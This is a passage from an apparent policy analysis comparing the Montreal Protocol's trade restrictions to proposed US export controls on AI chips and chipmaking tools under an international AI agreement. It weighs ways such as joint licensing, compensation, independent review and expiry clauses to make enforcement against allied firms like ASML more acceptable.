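The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a closer comparison because it restricts trade with non-parties. Parties had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. South Korea, whose electronics industry used the chemicals as solvents, joined in February 1992. Every UN member state has now ratified the protocol, so a treaty can use economic pressure and still win general acceptance.

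Unlike an FDPR, the protocol had each party control trade across its own borders. If Germany had stayed outside, the United States could have refused German chemicals, but the protocol gave it no authority over a German company's sales to Brazil. The parties also considered restricting products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. That proposal concerned imports, but it raised a problem similar to tracing a chip to the tool that made it.

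The parties also limited themselves. American manufacturers had to stop making the chemicals, and developing countries with low consumption got an extra ten years. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help those countries pay for the change, with a budget of $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Developed and developing countries had equal seats on its executive committee.

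The protocol also let parties keep trading with a country that had not joined if a meeting of the parties decided that the country was meeting the control measures and had supplied data to prove it. An AI agreement could use the same approach for the Netherlands, and all the parties would decide whether it was complying, instead of BIS.

The Montreal Protocol is a good precedent for withholding AI chips from countries that refuse to join an agreement, but a weak one for directing the exports of Dutch or Korean companies. Similar trade pressure might also work less well against chip producers, because a boycott of ASML or SK Hynix would quickly hurt the countries imposing it.

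### Making US enforcement easier to accept

Equal limits on American companies would answer Sjoerdsma's complaint most directly. If BIS applied a presumption of denial to ASML's machines going to a non-party, it would have to do the same for Nvidia's chips and American tools, and the United States would have to accept the agreement's training limits at home. A statute would make this more credible than a presidential promise. If Congress also wanted to protect allies against favouritism, it would be safer to let another body block American chip sales to a non-party than to have restrictions on allied machines lapse whenever Washington approved such a sale. With a lapse clause, one bad American decision would release the machines as well as the chips.

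Joint licensing would give producing countries some control over decisions about their own companies. Suppose the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each had a vote, and BIS could refuse a Dutch export only if at least three of the five agreed, so Washington would need to persuade two other governments. Japan, whose companies compete with ASML, might have to abstain on some lithography cases. This would work only if the United States sent people who understood the industry, but CSIS reports that BIS has lost experienced negotiators, cut staff-level contact with foreign governments and restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings.

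Compensation could make the costs fairer. Suri estimates that the MATCH Act could cost ASML up to $8 billion in Chinese revenue. If, for illustration, 35 percent of that were profit, replacing the profit would cost $2.8 billion, more than ten times the largest budget planned for the Montreal fund's first three years. The loss would be smaller if ASML could sell the machines to someone else. Parliaments might dislike paying a rich company not to trade, so guaranteed orders or better access to AI chips could be easier to defend. None of these measures would give Washington authority it otherwise lacked, since the Dutch government objects to the order itself as well as to its cost.

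Independent review would help with disputed facts, such as whether a buyer was really a front for a non-party. A panel could hear classified evidence in private and rule within 30 days, while the machine stayed at the factory. The panel would be of little value unless its decisions bound BIS. The United States would probably resist this. When World Trade Organization panels rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, it said it would not let the organisation review its security decisions.

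An expiry clause would limit how long allies were subject to rules they had not accepted. BIS's requirement would end when a country ratified, and could come up for renewal if the country had not ratified after, say, three years. The parties could then vote on whether to renew it, considering whether the government was still trying to join. An automatic end date would be riskier, because a reluctant government could wait for it. The clause would also need different wording for Taiwan, which could sign a safeguards-style agreement instead of ratifying.
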